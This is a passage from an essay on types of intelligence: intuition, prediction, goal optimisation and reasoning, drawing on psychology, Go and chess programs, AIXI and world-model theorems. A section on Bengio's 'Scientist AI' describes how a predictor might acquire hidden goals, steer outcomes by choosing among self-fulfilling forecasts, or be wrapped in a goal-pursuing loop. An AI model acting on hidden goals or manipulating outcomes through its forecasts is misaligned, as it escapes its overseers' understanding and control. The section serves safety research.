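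Stock picking lacks the regular patterns that reliable intuition depends on. If public information reliably showed that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price. Feedback doesn't help much either, because a share can rise for reasons unrelated to why someone bought it. A financial analyst may still judge well whether a company will succeed, since that is a different question from whether its shares are underpriced.

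Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his intuitions come true.

The colleague at the dam meets the conditions for only some judgements. In thirty years he has heard the gates open thousands of times, and when one jams he finds out within minutes, so he has good reason to trust his sense that a gate is behaving oddly. But he may never have seen a dam fail, so his feeling that the wall will hold deserves little weight. Even his experience with the gates could mislead him if he orders a repair whenever he feels uneasy, because he will never learn which gates would have worked anyway.

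A skilled hunch can be useful even if it is usually wrong. Suppose a gate develops a serious fault on one night in 200, and the colleague feels uneasy on half of those nights and on 1% of the others. In 20,000 nights there would be 100 faults, and he would be uneasy on 50 of those nights and on 199 others. His unease would be right only about one time in five. But a fault would be about forty times as likely on a night when he was uneasy as on an average night, which is enough reason to send someone to inspect the gates.

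### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared forecasts by experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better almost every time. In 2000 a meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues combined the results of 136 comparisons, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas did better in 63, the experts did better in eight, and there was no real difference in 65.

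In 2013, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about hiring and university admissions. Predictions about job applicants correlated with their later job performance at 0.44 when a formula combined the information about them, and at 0.28 when people combined it using their own judgement.

Formulas can be more accurate than experts partly because they are consistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had to decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each test score and turned each clinician's weights into a formula. The formulas were almost always more accurate on new cases than the clinicians they were based on. They contained nothing the clinicians didn't know, but they gave the same answer to the same case every time.

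These results don't show that expert intuition is generally poor. Most of the studies concerned outcomes that are hard to predict from any cues, which is where Kahneman and Klein would expect intuition to fail. The experts may also have thought carefully about their answers, so the studies compare formulas with human judgement as a whole and not with intuition alone. Someone also has to choose a formula's variables and collect many similar cases, so nobody could have written one for infections in newborns using cues that only the nurses had noticed.

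### Networks with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, has a neural network that can choose a move at once. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. This resembles intuition because the network learned from experience and can't output any reasoning steps.

The full program also searches. It follows a possible line of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that have looked good so far. When it reaches a position it has not yet examined, the network estimates who is winning, and the program uses this estimate to revise its assessment of the moves that led there. It repeats this many times and plays the move it has tried most often. (DeepMind also used the results of the search to train the network.)

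David Silver and colleagues rated the network alone at 3,055 Elo and the full program at 5,185. The expected score of the stronger player is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where *d* is the difference in ratings. Here *d* is 2,130, so the network alone should win about one game in 211,000 against the full program. Nobody has tested this directly, and the formula may be unreliable for such a large gap. It worked well for a smaller one. The full program was rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master, an earlier version, so it should have won about 87 games in a hundred, and it won 89.

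Even without search, the network was a strong player, rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil in 2015.

Chess networks have come closer to doing without search. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one on ten million games, with moves scored by the chess program Stockfish. The network rated each legal move without examining the replies, and the system played the highest-rated one. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895, which the researchers described as grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was only about 2,300.

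This achievement depended on search in two ways. The network learned from scores that Stockfish had produced by searching. The researchers also let Stockfish choose among the network's top moves once the network was winning overwhelmingly, because it sometimes made aimless moves instead of finishing the game.

A network that answers at once may also be doing more than recognising patterns. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, another chess program, and found that in some positions it internally represented the best move two turns ahead, and that this affected its choice of move. The network had apparently learned to look ahead a little. People who reach an answer by intuition may likewise go through steps they can't report.

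### Habits and planning

Reinforcement learning has a similar contrast between *model-free* methods, which store how well actions have worked, and *model-based* methods, which use a model of the environment to predict the results of actions. AlphaGo Zero's search is model-based because it uses the rules of Go to work out the position after each move.

Animals seem to use both methods. In 1982 Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar, then made them ill after they ate it, so that they no longer wanted it. Rats that had earned 100 rewards then pressed the lever less, but those that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as before. With enough practice, pressing had become a habit that didn't depend on wanting the sugar. The clerk who evacuates the valley according to a number on his card could likewise keep doing so after the reason for it had gone.

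*Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) compares learned networks to System 1 and programs that solve problems from a model to System 2. A planning program can tackle an unfamiliar problem if someone describes it in a form the program accepts, but the calculation may take far too long. A trained network answers quickly, but Geffner argues that it can handle new problems only if it has been trained on related ones. Chess masters have the same limitation when the pieces are placed at random.

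### A kind of task or a way of doing one

The main objection to listing intuition as a fourth kind of intelligence is that the other three are tasks, while intuition is a way of doing them. Symbolic reasoning, prediction and goal optimisation can each be done by intuition or by working out the answer step by step.

| Task | Worked out | Recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning | The officer derives from the rulebook, line by line, that the road must close | A logician sees at a glance that an argument is invalid |
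| Prediction | A forecaster calculates the chance of a flood from rainfall records | A nurse senses that a baby will soon be seriously ill |
| Goal optimisation | Ruth multiplies each harm by its probability and compares the results | A chess master with two seconds left plays the move that looks right |

The objection is largely correct, since there are clear examples of all six combinations of three tasks and two ways of doing them. A list of tasks should therefore have three items, and the two ways of doing them should be listed separately. The two ways differ in degree, since a fire commander uses both when he recognises a plan and then thinks it through.

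However, some intuitive judgements don't fit neatly into any row. A native speaker of English immediately hears that "she the gate opened" is wrong, but usually can't state the rule. The speaker isn't deriving a conclusion, forecasting anything or choosing an action, and it seems forced to call the judgement a prediction about what other speakers would accept. Recognition may therefore be a task in its own right as well as a way of doing the other tasks.

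Intuition is also worth studying separately because a person or machine can do the same task much better by intuition than by deliberation, or the reverse. AlphaGo Zero's network alone is rated more than 2,000 Elo points below the full program, which also uses search. A test that ignored this difference might not show how someone would cope with an unfamiliar problem.

It is much less clear that intuition is a single ability. Kahneman and Klein think that talent affects how quickly people develop skilled intuitions, and *The smart intuitor* links cognitive capacity to correct first answers, so there may be some general gift for learning patterns. But the patterns people learn are specific to a field. A chess master's knowledge of positions doesn't help in hearing a faulty gate, and the colleague's thirty years at the dam won't help him choose shares. So it makes little sense to ask whether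 good reasoners also have good intuition without saying what the intuition is about.

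## Can one kind be built from another?

If one kind of intelligence could be built entirely from another, the list wouldn't need all four. Some researchers have tried to reduce all four to a single ideal agent or to prediction alone. Others make the weaker claim that one kind can't exist without another.

### An agent with unlimited computing power

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argues that his ideal agent AIXI has most or all of the abilities that make up intelligence, although its definition fits on one line. AIXI lives for *m* cycles. In each one it acts, then receives an observation and a reward. Its action in cycle *k* is

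*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] × Σ(*q*) 2^(−*ℓ*(*q*))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a*, *o*, *r* | An action, an observation and a reward |
| arg max, max | Choose the action that makes everything to the right as large as possible |
| Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) | Add up over everything the environment might return in cycle *k* |
| [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] | The total reward from now until the end |
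| Σ(*q*) | Add up over every program *q* that would respond to AIXI's actions with exactly these observations and rewards |
| 2^(−*ℓ*(*q*)) | The weight of a program, which halves with every extra bit of its length *ℓ* |

AIXI treats each program that fits its experience as a hypothesis about its environment and takes the action with the highest weighted average reward across those hypotheses.

Suppose AIXI has one cycle left and only two programs still fit its history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter program gets four times the weight, so their shares are 0.8 and 0.2. Pulling the left lever earns 5 if the shorter program is correct and 0 if the longer one is. Pulling the right lever earns 3 if the shorter program is correct and 10 if the longer one is. The left lever is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 on average and the right lever 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4, so AIXI pulls the right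 lever. With more cycles left, it would work backwards from the last, alternately choosing the best action and averaging over the environment's possible responses.

Hutter's argument is roughly as follows.

1. An agent is intelligent to the extent that it does well in a wide range of environments.
2. AIXI does this better than any other agent.
3. If an ability such as reasoning helps an agent do well, AIXI must therefore have that ability, or something as good.
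4. AIXI has only two built-in elements, which are learning from experience and planning, so all its other abilities must come from those.

The first premise defines intelligence in terms of goal optimisation. The second holds only relative to a choice of reference computer, and that choice can badly distort the ranking. Hutter writes that most of his claims about particular abilities still need proof.

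| Kind | Its place in AIXI, according to Hutter |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Built in, through the weighted programs |
| Goal optimisation | Built in, through the alternation of choosing and averaging |
| Symbolic reasoning | Not built in. Hutter expects AIXI to learn logic if logic helps it earn reward, but has not proved it |
| Intuition | Not on his list. The nearest item is pattern recognition, which he reduces to prediction |

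Hutter leaves logic out because he thinks no knowledge of the world is certain. He regards deduction as an ideal limit that applies when probabilities are extremely close to 0 or 1. This works for a short argument about a gauge, but "extremely close" may not be close enough for a long proof. If each line of a 17-million-line proof had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, we should expect 17 wrong lines.

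AIXI could avoid such errors by calculating everything exactly, since it has unlimited computing power. But that also makes it a poor guide to how the four kinds are related in agents without it. The hard part of a proof is choosing the steps, and an agent that can instantly try every sequence of steps doesn't need to choose well. AIXI doesn't need intuition either, because recognising an answer is useful only if working it out takes time. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero wouldn't need its neural network if it could search every game of Go to the end.

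Minds with limited resources need both symbolic reasoning and intuition. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a physicist who knows the laws that govern flowing water. Her brain still relies on quick approximations in daily life, because calculating the path of every particle would take far too long. Symbolic reasoning and intuition are therefore separate skills only for minds with limited resources, which include every mind that anyone can build or meet.

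Prediction and goal optimisation remain separate even with unlimited computing. If AIXI tried to minimise its total reward, the programs and their weights would stay the same, but its choices would be quite different. So even if Hutter's argument succeeds completely, it reduces the four kinds to two, not one. The two are also separate in practical approximations of AIXI. Hutter describes one that learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. It predicts with a method from data compression and plans with a search method from computer Go.

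### Prediction alone

Data compression is one reason to think that prediction is the more basic of the two. A program that gives the next word a probability of 1/2 needs one bit to store it, while one that gives it 1/8 needs three. Better predictions therefore make smaller files. Hutter runs a contest to compress text from Wikipedia, on the grounds that compressing well is closely related to predicting well, and ultimately to acting intelligently.

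Chen examines the view that intelligence is simply the ability to predict, comparing six definitions by four criteria from Carnap: similarity to the everyday word, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. These criteria can conflict. Carnap's example was "fish", which once covered whales and seals. When zoologists excluded mammals, the concept became less similar to the everyday one but more useful. A definition of intelligence can also depart somewhat from ordinary usage, but one based on how fast someone runs 100 metres would depart too far.

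Chen finds that prediction explains a lot and is practical to test, but that it can't adequately explain how predictions lead to behaviour and benefits. Chen's *extended predictive hypothesis* therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. Chen calls the ability to benefit "gainability". The hypothesis also divides prediction into spontaneous and reactive forms to account for creativity, learning and planning.

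The officers at the dam show why something like the second part is necessary. Mara's forecasts were already as good as Ruth's, so improving them would not have corrected her decision to stay.

A defender of prediction could reply that choosing an action is also a prediction problem. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes how a single model can both predict outcomes and choose actions through *conditional prediction*, or predicting one thing given another. The model can predict what will happen after a given action, and it can also start from a desired outcome and predict the action that came before it.

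The simplest version of this fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose again that the chance of a flood is 0.3, evacuating costs 10 and an unprotected flood costs 50. An officer uses a perfect predictor to find out what her predecessors did on nights that cost nothing. The correct prediction is that they always stayed, because evacuating would have cost 10, but they were lucky that no flood came. If she copies them, she will lose an average of 15 a night, compared with 10 if she evacuates.

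She could instead ask for the average loss from each action and choose the action with the smaller loss. This works, but she is then comparing actions by how well their expected results serve a goal, which is goal optimisation. Comparing two actions is easy, but Go has far too many possible plans to compare them all, so much of the skill lies in deciding which to examine. She also has to supply the goal, because measuring benefit requires deciding what counts as a benefit, and Ruth and Ines would decide differently. Chen is therefore right that prediction alone can't choose an action, though it can provide most of what the choice requires.

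### Why reaching goals requires prediction

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without any internal model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that agents that reach a wide enough range of goals must have such a model.

A *world model* here means an estimate, for every state of the environment and every action, of how likely each next state is. The theorem makes these assumptions:

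- The environment has a finite number of states, its probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent has at least two actions, always sees the full state, and never chooses at random.
- For every goal made up of at most *n* sub-goals, the agent succeeds at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent would.

If *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, then an observer can work out an estimate of *P* from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

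√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

For the best possible agent (*δ* = 0) and an event with a probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle 51 sub-goals, and at most 0.01 if it can handle 5,001. An agent that succeeds only half as often needs about twice as many sub-goals to guarantee the same accuracy. So an agent may fail quite often and still need an accurate model, if its goals contain enough sub-goals.

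The observer extracts the model by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a robot at the dam has to pull a lever ten times, clearing the gate after each pull, and the gate jams on 30% of pulls. The robot must first press a blue or a red button. If it presses blue, it succeeds when the gate jams at most *r* times, and if it presses red, it succeeds when the gate jams more than *r* times.

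| *r* | Chance of success with blue | Chance of success with red | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Red |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Blue |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Blue |

The observer sees only which button the robot presses. A robot that always chooses the better button switches from red to blue at *r* = 3, so the observer can infer that the chance of a jam is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With a hundred pulls, a switch at *r* = 30 would narrow the range to between about 0.296 and 0.306. The two buttons are almost equally good near the switch, so a less competent robot may switch a little early or late, which gives the observer a wider range. The observer can recover the whole model by repeating this for every state, action and result.

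This doesn't work for agents that look only one step ahead. Suppose the robot has two levers and cares only whether the gate is open a moment later. It should pull the lever that works more often. An observer can infer from its choice which lever is better, but not whether the levers work on 90% and 80% of pulls or on 20% and 10%. Such an agent can choose perfectly with only a ranking of its actions. Richens and colleagues proved that for goals of this kind, even an ideal agent's choices put no limits on the individual probabilities.

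They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the assumptions. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Two papers from 2026 weaken the assumptions. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved that good average performance is enough, even for agents that sometimes choose at random. He also showed that, under suitable assumptions, the model gives the results of interventions, such as what will happen if the robot pulls the lever. But it doesn't generally determine what would have happened last night if the robot had pulled a different lever.

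*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also covers agents that choose at random, provided they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. The limit makes sense because a robot that chose its button by tossing a coin would succeed half the time while revealing nothing about the gate. For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes needs only goals with two alternatives, and the error shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

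Cifuentes' extension to environments that the agent can't fully see is less impressive than it sounds, because it applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals in the proof concern the real states and have no time limit, so after its first choice the agent can move at random until it has succeeded or failed, and may never know which. Cifuentes acknowledges that if the goals concerned what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the underlying world at all.

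The theorem also proves less about prediction than the paper's title may suggest, for three reasons. First, "contain" means only that someone could work out the model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses a model to plan. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent works, so it would also apply to an enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and situation. Such a table would hold the information needed for a forecast but could not produce one itself.

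Second, the goals in the proof are close to forecasting questions. A robot that presses blue is in effect betting that the gate will jam at most *r* times, and it isn't surprising that an agent that bets well on frequencies must have information about them. But everyday goals can involve similar choices. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can try to repair a machine or look for an engineer. To choose well, it needs some idea of which is more likely to succeed. They also expect, but have not proved, that many other sets of tasks would require an agent to learn a model.

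Third, the agent needs to know only what its goals test, as Nayebi stresses, and it can ignore rare events. If a flood has a probability of 0.01, an ideal agent that handles 101 sub-goals could have a model that is wrong by up to 0.014, so it could treat the flood as impossible.

Current AI agents seem to have partial models of this sort. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) argues that agents built on language models have only implicit and fragmented world models, spread across the network, the instructions, the stored documents and the surrounding code. This makes the models hard to inspect or update. Partial models are consistent with the theorem, since an agent that succeeds only at some goals needs only part of the model.

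### Whether prediction requires goals

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that prediction in turn depends on steering, because good predictions often rest on experiments that someone has to plan. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they add that even without experiments, a thinker has to choose which thoughts to have and in what order, which they also count as steering. They conclude that nobody can build a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts.

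Both points are plausible, but they don't establish that the predictor must have goals of its own. Someone has to steer, but a predictor can use the results of experiments that people planned, as a language model does when it learns from scientific papers.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have based a research programme on that gap. In 2025 they proposed a *Scientist AI*, which would explain and predict without trying to bring anything about. One component would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to any question. The system would keep no memory between questions, so the same question would always get the same answer.

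Bengio and colleagues think that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. They want to keep the intelligence, restrict the ability to act, and remove the goals. A system has a goal, in their sense, if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A picture-sorting program trained only for accuracy has no such preference, but it would have one if its designers counted mistakes about cats twice as heavily as mistakes about dogs.

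They answer the argument from experiments by proposing to choose experiments by calculation. Suppose a gate keeps jamming, and the cause is equally likely to be rust or the motor. Oiling the hinge should fix the gate nine times in ten if the cause is rust, but only one time in ten if it is the motor. Either result would raise the probability of one cause from 50% to 90%, which reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.47. Counting jams for another month would not reduce it if both causes would produce the same number. The Scientist AI can work this out from its own probabilities and suggest oiling the hinge, which a person can then do.

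This is a good answer to the claim that the predictor must have goals in the outside world. But choosing the most informative experiment is still goal optimisation as defined here, because it involves comparing actions by how well they serve the goal of learning which theory is right. People have set this goal, however, and can inspect the calculation.

In a later version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) treat trains of thought similarly. They compare a network's immediate estimate to fast thinking. For slow thinking, they add an "Explainer", which suggests statements that bear on the question. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is and uses the results to improve its answer. For example, a good sketch of a proof can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a first impression does. When a task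 such as creative thought needs more agency than this, they would put that agency in ordinary computer code outside the predictor, where people can check it.

Bengio's team discuss several ways a pure predictor could still come to influence the world. If its training rewarded long-run accuracy, it might learn to make the world more predictable. It may also be able to choose between accurate forecasts. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can cause customers to withdraw their money, while a forecast that it will survive can keep them calm. Either forecast would then be correct, so a predictor with a hidden preference could choose between them without losing accuracy.

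The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. The 2026 paper adds a rule that training must use a fixed set of data and must never favour a predictor because of what its answers caused. This is the meaning of "disinterested" in its title. A predictor trained this way can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training doesn't reward it for causing them.

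A language model that learns to continue human writing may pick up the writers' goals along with their words. A disinterested predictor is instead supposed to treat those words as evidence about the writers and the world. Its training data distinguishes "someone wrote that the dam is safe" from "the dam is safe".

For their safety argument, Bengio's team proved that training produces a dangerous predictor with probability at most *C* × *R*. If predictors are grouped by how well they do in training, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous in any group, and training could multiply this share by at most a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million.

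They argue that both numbers are small but have not measured them. *R* should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly underestimating the danger of the same plan, and a random predictor is unlikely to make them. *C* should be small because training never rewards harm directly.

The argument from trains of thought challenges *C*. If predictors become more accurate by organising their thoughts around longer-term aims, training for accuracy will favour those that do. It is unclear whether such aims would be limited to answering the question or extend to the outside world. Bengio's team reply that a hidden goal-seeker would either show up in the explanations or have to maintain a rare pattern of errors. They concede that some of what a network represents may never appear in its explanations.

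The 2026 paper is also a specification rather than a working system. It sets requirements for separating facts from claims in the training data but gives no finished method. Its guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents built around the predictor.

Building such an agent could take little more than a good predictor. The 2025 paper warns that a user could repeatedly ask the Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carry out the answers, and report back what happened. The predictor and the loop together would pursue that goal, even though the predictor itself would have none. The difference between prediction and goal optimisation is therefore important for safety but easily lost in practice.

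### What a requirement implies

Even if one ability requires another, a mind need not be equally good at both. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that reliably reaches goals that take many steps must have good information about its environment. An agent with good information may still plan badly, though. They note that their method could underestimate what an agent that plans badly knows, because its poor choices would hide its knowledge.

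The correlation between two abilities then depends on how many people fall below the minimum. Suppose nobody can decide well without forecasting well. Among 300 officers, 100 do both well, 100 forecast well but decide badly, and 100 do both badly. The correlation is 0.5. Now suppose the necessary forecasting is easy, so that 98 of every 100 officers can do it, and half of those 98 decide well. Deciding well still requires forecasting well, but the correlation is only 0.14.

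A mind may also be unable to use the required ability for anything else. The volunteers who ran the simulated sugar factory learned to control its output without getting better at answering questions about it. The theorem doesn't apply to them because they had only one goal, but their results show that people can act on information that they can't use to make a forecast.

Finally, the theorem concerns a single environment. A robot that can reach every goal at the dam must have information about gates and water, but it could still be bad at predicting elections.

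## Do the four go together in people?

Scores on different mental tests tend to correlate, a pattern called the positive manifold, and this extends to tests close to the four kinds of intelligence discussed here. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024), Merkle, Petrov and colleagues gave 170 people tests of reasoning, probability, decision-making and knowledge, which produced twenty scores per person. Of the 190 correlations between pairs of scores, all but two were positive.

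A positive correlation between two abilities doesn't show that one helps the other. Psychologists have three main explanations of the positive manifold, and each has different implications for whether one ability helps another.

### Why test scores correlate

Charles Spearman attributed the correlations between mental abilities to a single common cause, general ability, which he compared to a supply of mental energy. Suppose general ability correlates at 0.8 with deduction and at 0.6 with forecasting, and nothing else links deduction to forecasting. The two will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, although neither helps the other. Practising deduction would improve forecasting only if it raised general ability.

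The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued from 1916 that the correlations don't require a single cause. He supposed that the mind has a very large number of small, independent elements and that each test draws on a sample of them. If there are 100 elements, and deduction and forecasting each use 50 at random, they share about 25, so their correlation is about 25/50, or 0.5. Thomson generated artificial test scores this way by throwing dice, and they showed the same pattern of correlations that Spearman had taken as evidence for one cause. On his theory, practice at one task helps with another to the extent that it strengthens elements they share.

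In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities help each other to grow, which they called *mutualism*, after the ecological term for species that benefit each other. In a simple version, an officer's deduction score settles at her own limit for deduction plus a quarter of her forecasting score, and her forecasting score settles at its own limit plus a quarter of her deduction score. If both limits are 30, both scores settle at 40. If her limit for deduction were 60 instead, deduction would settle at 72 and forecasting at 48. Across many officers whose two limits are unrelated and vary equally, the scores would correlate at 0.47. If mutualism is right, a lasting improvement in one ability will spread to others, though in this example forecasting gains only 8 points when deduction gains 32.

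Test scores from a single occasion can't settle the question. David Bartholomew, Ian Deary and Martin Lawn argued in 2009 that Spearman's and Thomson's theories fit such scores equally well. Measurements over time are more informative. In 2017 Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported on 785 people aged 14 to 25 who took tests of vocabulary and matrix reasoning twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with higher scores on either test gained more on the other. Mutualism predicts this, while a single common cause doesn't obviously predict it. But an unmeasured factor, such as better schooling, could also produce it.

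The three explanations are compatible. Two abilities could share some elements, help each other to grow, and both depend on general health.

### Reasoning and prediction

Most studies of how reasoning relates to other abilities measure reasoning with Raven's matrices or similar tests of fluid intelligence. These tests measure symbolic reasoning only roughly, because people have to find the rules as well as apply them.

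The largest body of evidence on forecasting comes from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions over two years, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. Forecasting was a fairly unified skill, in that people who did well on yes-or-no questions also tended to do well on questions with several possible answers, and those who did well on one region tended to do well on others. The hundred people who were most accurate on the first 25 questions stayed ahead of the hundred least accurate for the rest of the two years.

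Raven's scores correlated with accuracy at only 0.23, and scores on a short test of problems like the bat and the ball correlated at 0.15. Knowledge of current affairs predicted accuracy about as well as reasoning did. The correlation with Raven's fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues think this suggests that practice can make up for lower ability, at least among people who are above average, though the later questions also differed from the earlier ones.

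These figures probably understate the relation in the general population. Every forecaster had a degree, and on average they did as well on the bat-and-ball problems as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A narrow range of ability lowers a correlation, because reasoning varies less while everything else that affects forecasts still varies as much. If reasoning and forecasting correlate at 0.5 among people in general, they will correlate at only about 0.33 among people in the top half for reasoning.

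Merkle and colleagues found a much stronger relation in a more varied group they recruited on Facebook. The table shows how some of their tests correlated with a set of puzzles like Raven's.

| Test | What people do | Correlation with matrix puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator neglect | Choose between chances such as 1 in 10 and 9 in 100 | 0.58 |
| Number series | Continue a sequence of numbers | 0.57 |
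| Cognitive reflection | Solve problems like the bat and the ball | 0.55 |
| Decision rules | Choose a product by following a stated rule | 0.54 |
| Bayesian updating | Revise a probability as evidence arrives | 0.45 (easy version), 0.48 (hard version) |
| Time series | Extend a series of past values | 0.19 |

*Bayesian updating* is a method for changing a probability in response to evidence, worked out by Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century minister. Suppose one bag of chips is 70% red and 30% blue, and another is 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws two red chips and then a blue one, putting each back before the next draw. The probability of this result is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 with the first bag and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 with the second. The chance that they picked the first bag is therefore 0.147/(0.147 + 0.063), or 70%.

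The 170 people also forecast 15 real quantities. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, explains that each person answers this type of question with five rising estimates. Someone forecasting the water level behind the dam next month would start with a level the water will almost certainly exceed and end with one it will almost certainly stay below. A combined score from all the cognitive tests correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.71. In a second study, with 1,194 people and 36 questions, the correlation was 0.67. The tests thus accounted for 45 to 50% of the variation in accuracy.

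The wider range of ability explains only part of the gap between 0.23 and 0.7. Merkle's figure also combines twenty scores instead of using one, which reduces the effect of luck. Some of the tests already resemble forecasting because they involve probabilities or trends. The forecasting questions were about quantities with a history, such as economic figures, rather than events such as the fall of a dictator. Most of the tests were also better at distinguishing weak forecasters from average ones than good ones from the best, so they may be less useful in a group like Mellers's.

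Surprisingly, the time-series test, which looks most like forecasting, had one of the weakest correlations with matrix puzzles. Its correlations with the other nineteen scores were all 0.30 or below. The test may be noisy, or spotting how a trend will continue may be a partly separate skill.

The same research project produced a one-hour test for finding good forecasters. The latest version of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, reports that the test explains 75% of the differences in people's accuracy about a wide variety of events, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.87. But the test includes real forecasting questions as well as the cognitive tasks, and past forecasts are a good guide to future ones, so the 75% doesn't measure how much forecasting depends on reasoning.

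Bayesian reasoning and sensitivity to base rates predicted accuracy even among people with the same general intelligence, and this result matters more for how the kinds relate. A *base rate* is how common something is before considering the particular case, such as floods on three nights in ten. If two officers are equally good at matrix puzzles, the one who starts from three in ten and adjusts it properly for tonight's rain should forecast better.

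Even able people often struggle to take account of base rates, such as how common a disease is. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, give the example of a virus that infects one person in a thousand. A test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5% of people who don't have it. When asked how likely it is that someone with a positive result is infected, people most often say 95%. The right answer is about 2%, because a group of 1,000 will have about 50 false positives and one true infection. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, a review of research on such problems, reports that people with higher Raven's scores do better on some versions but still usually do poorly. Two of the studies it covers found no relation between performance and cognitive reflection, which suggests that stopping to think doesn't help much if someone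 doesn't know how to use a base rate.

### Reasoning and goal optimisation

Simulations like the sugar factory are the nearest thing to a direct test of goal optimisation, because people choose actions and see how close they get to a goal. In an influential study in the early 1980s, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues had 48 students each act as mayor of Lohhausen, a simulated town with about 2,000 variables, from tax rates to housing. Scores on intelligence tests barely predicted who ran the town well, which suggested that intelligence hardly mattered.

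Later work has overturned this as a general conclusion. In 2015 Matthias Stadler and colleagues combined 47 studies, with 13,740 participants, that compared people's scores on intelligence tests with how well they controlled simulated systems. The average correlation was 0.43, rising to nearly 0.6 for newer tests that give each person several small systems instead of one large one. In a typical small system, the person moves a few sliders to find out what they affect, then tries to bring the outputs to target values.

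The newer tests are probably more reliable, since a bad start on one system doesn't ruin the whole result. Their goals are also clearer. Dörner's students had only a vague instruction to look after the town's wellbeing, so a low score could reflect a different idea of wellbeing, as with Ines and Ruth at the dam. Critics object that working out what three sliders do is much like solving a reasoning puzzle. If so, the correlation is higher partly because the test of goal optimisation has become more like a test of fluid intelligence, and running a complicated town well may still depend on other things.

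Psychologists have also studied goal optimisation as part of *rationality*. They usually divide rationality into choosing the best means to one's goals, which is goal optimisation, and holding beliefs that fit the evidence, which is closer to prediction. Keith Stanovich has argued for many years that intelligence tests miss both. According to Stanovich and West, performance on tasks that involve probabilities or scientific reasoning correlates with intelligence at only about 0.20 to 0.35. *Myside bias*, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it supports one's own opinion, is almost unrelated to intelligence among university students.

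They also report that some well-known errors are largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of a problem. Suppose one group of officers hears that a plan will save 90 of 100 villagers, and another hears that ten will die. If the first group likes the plan better, the wording has affected their judgement. An able officer would notice that the two plans are the same if she saw both versions, but she sees only one. This suggests that intelligence helps people avoid an inconsistency they have noticed more than it helps them notice one.

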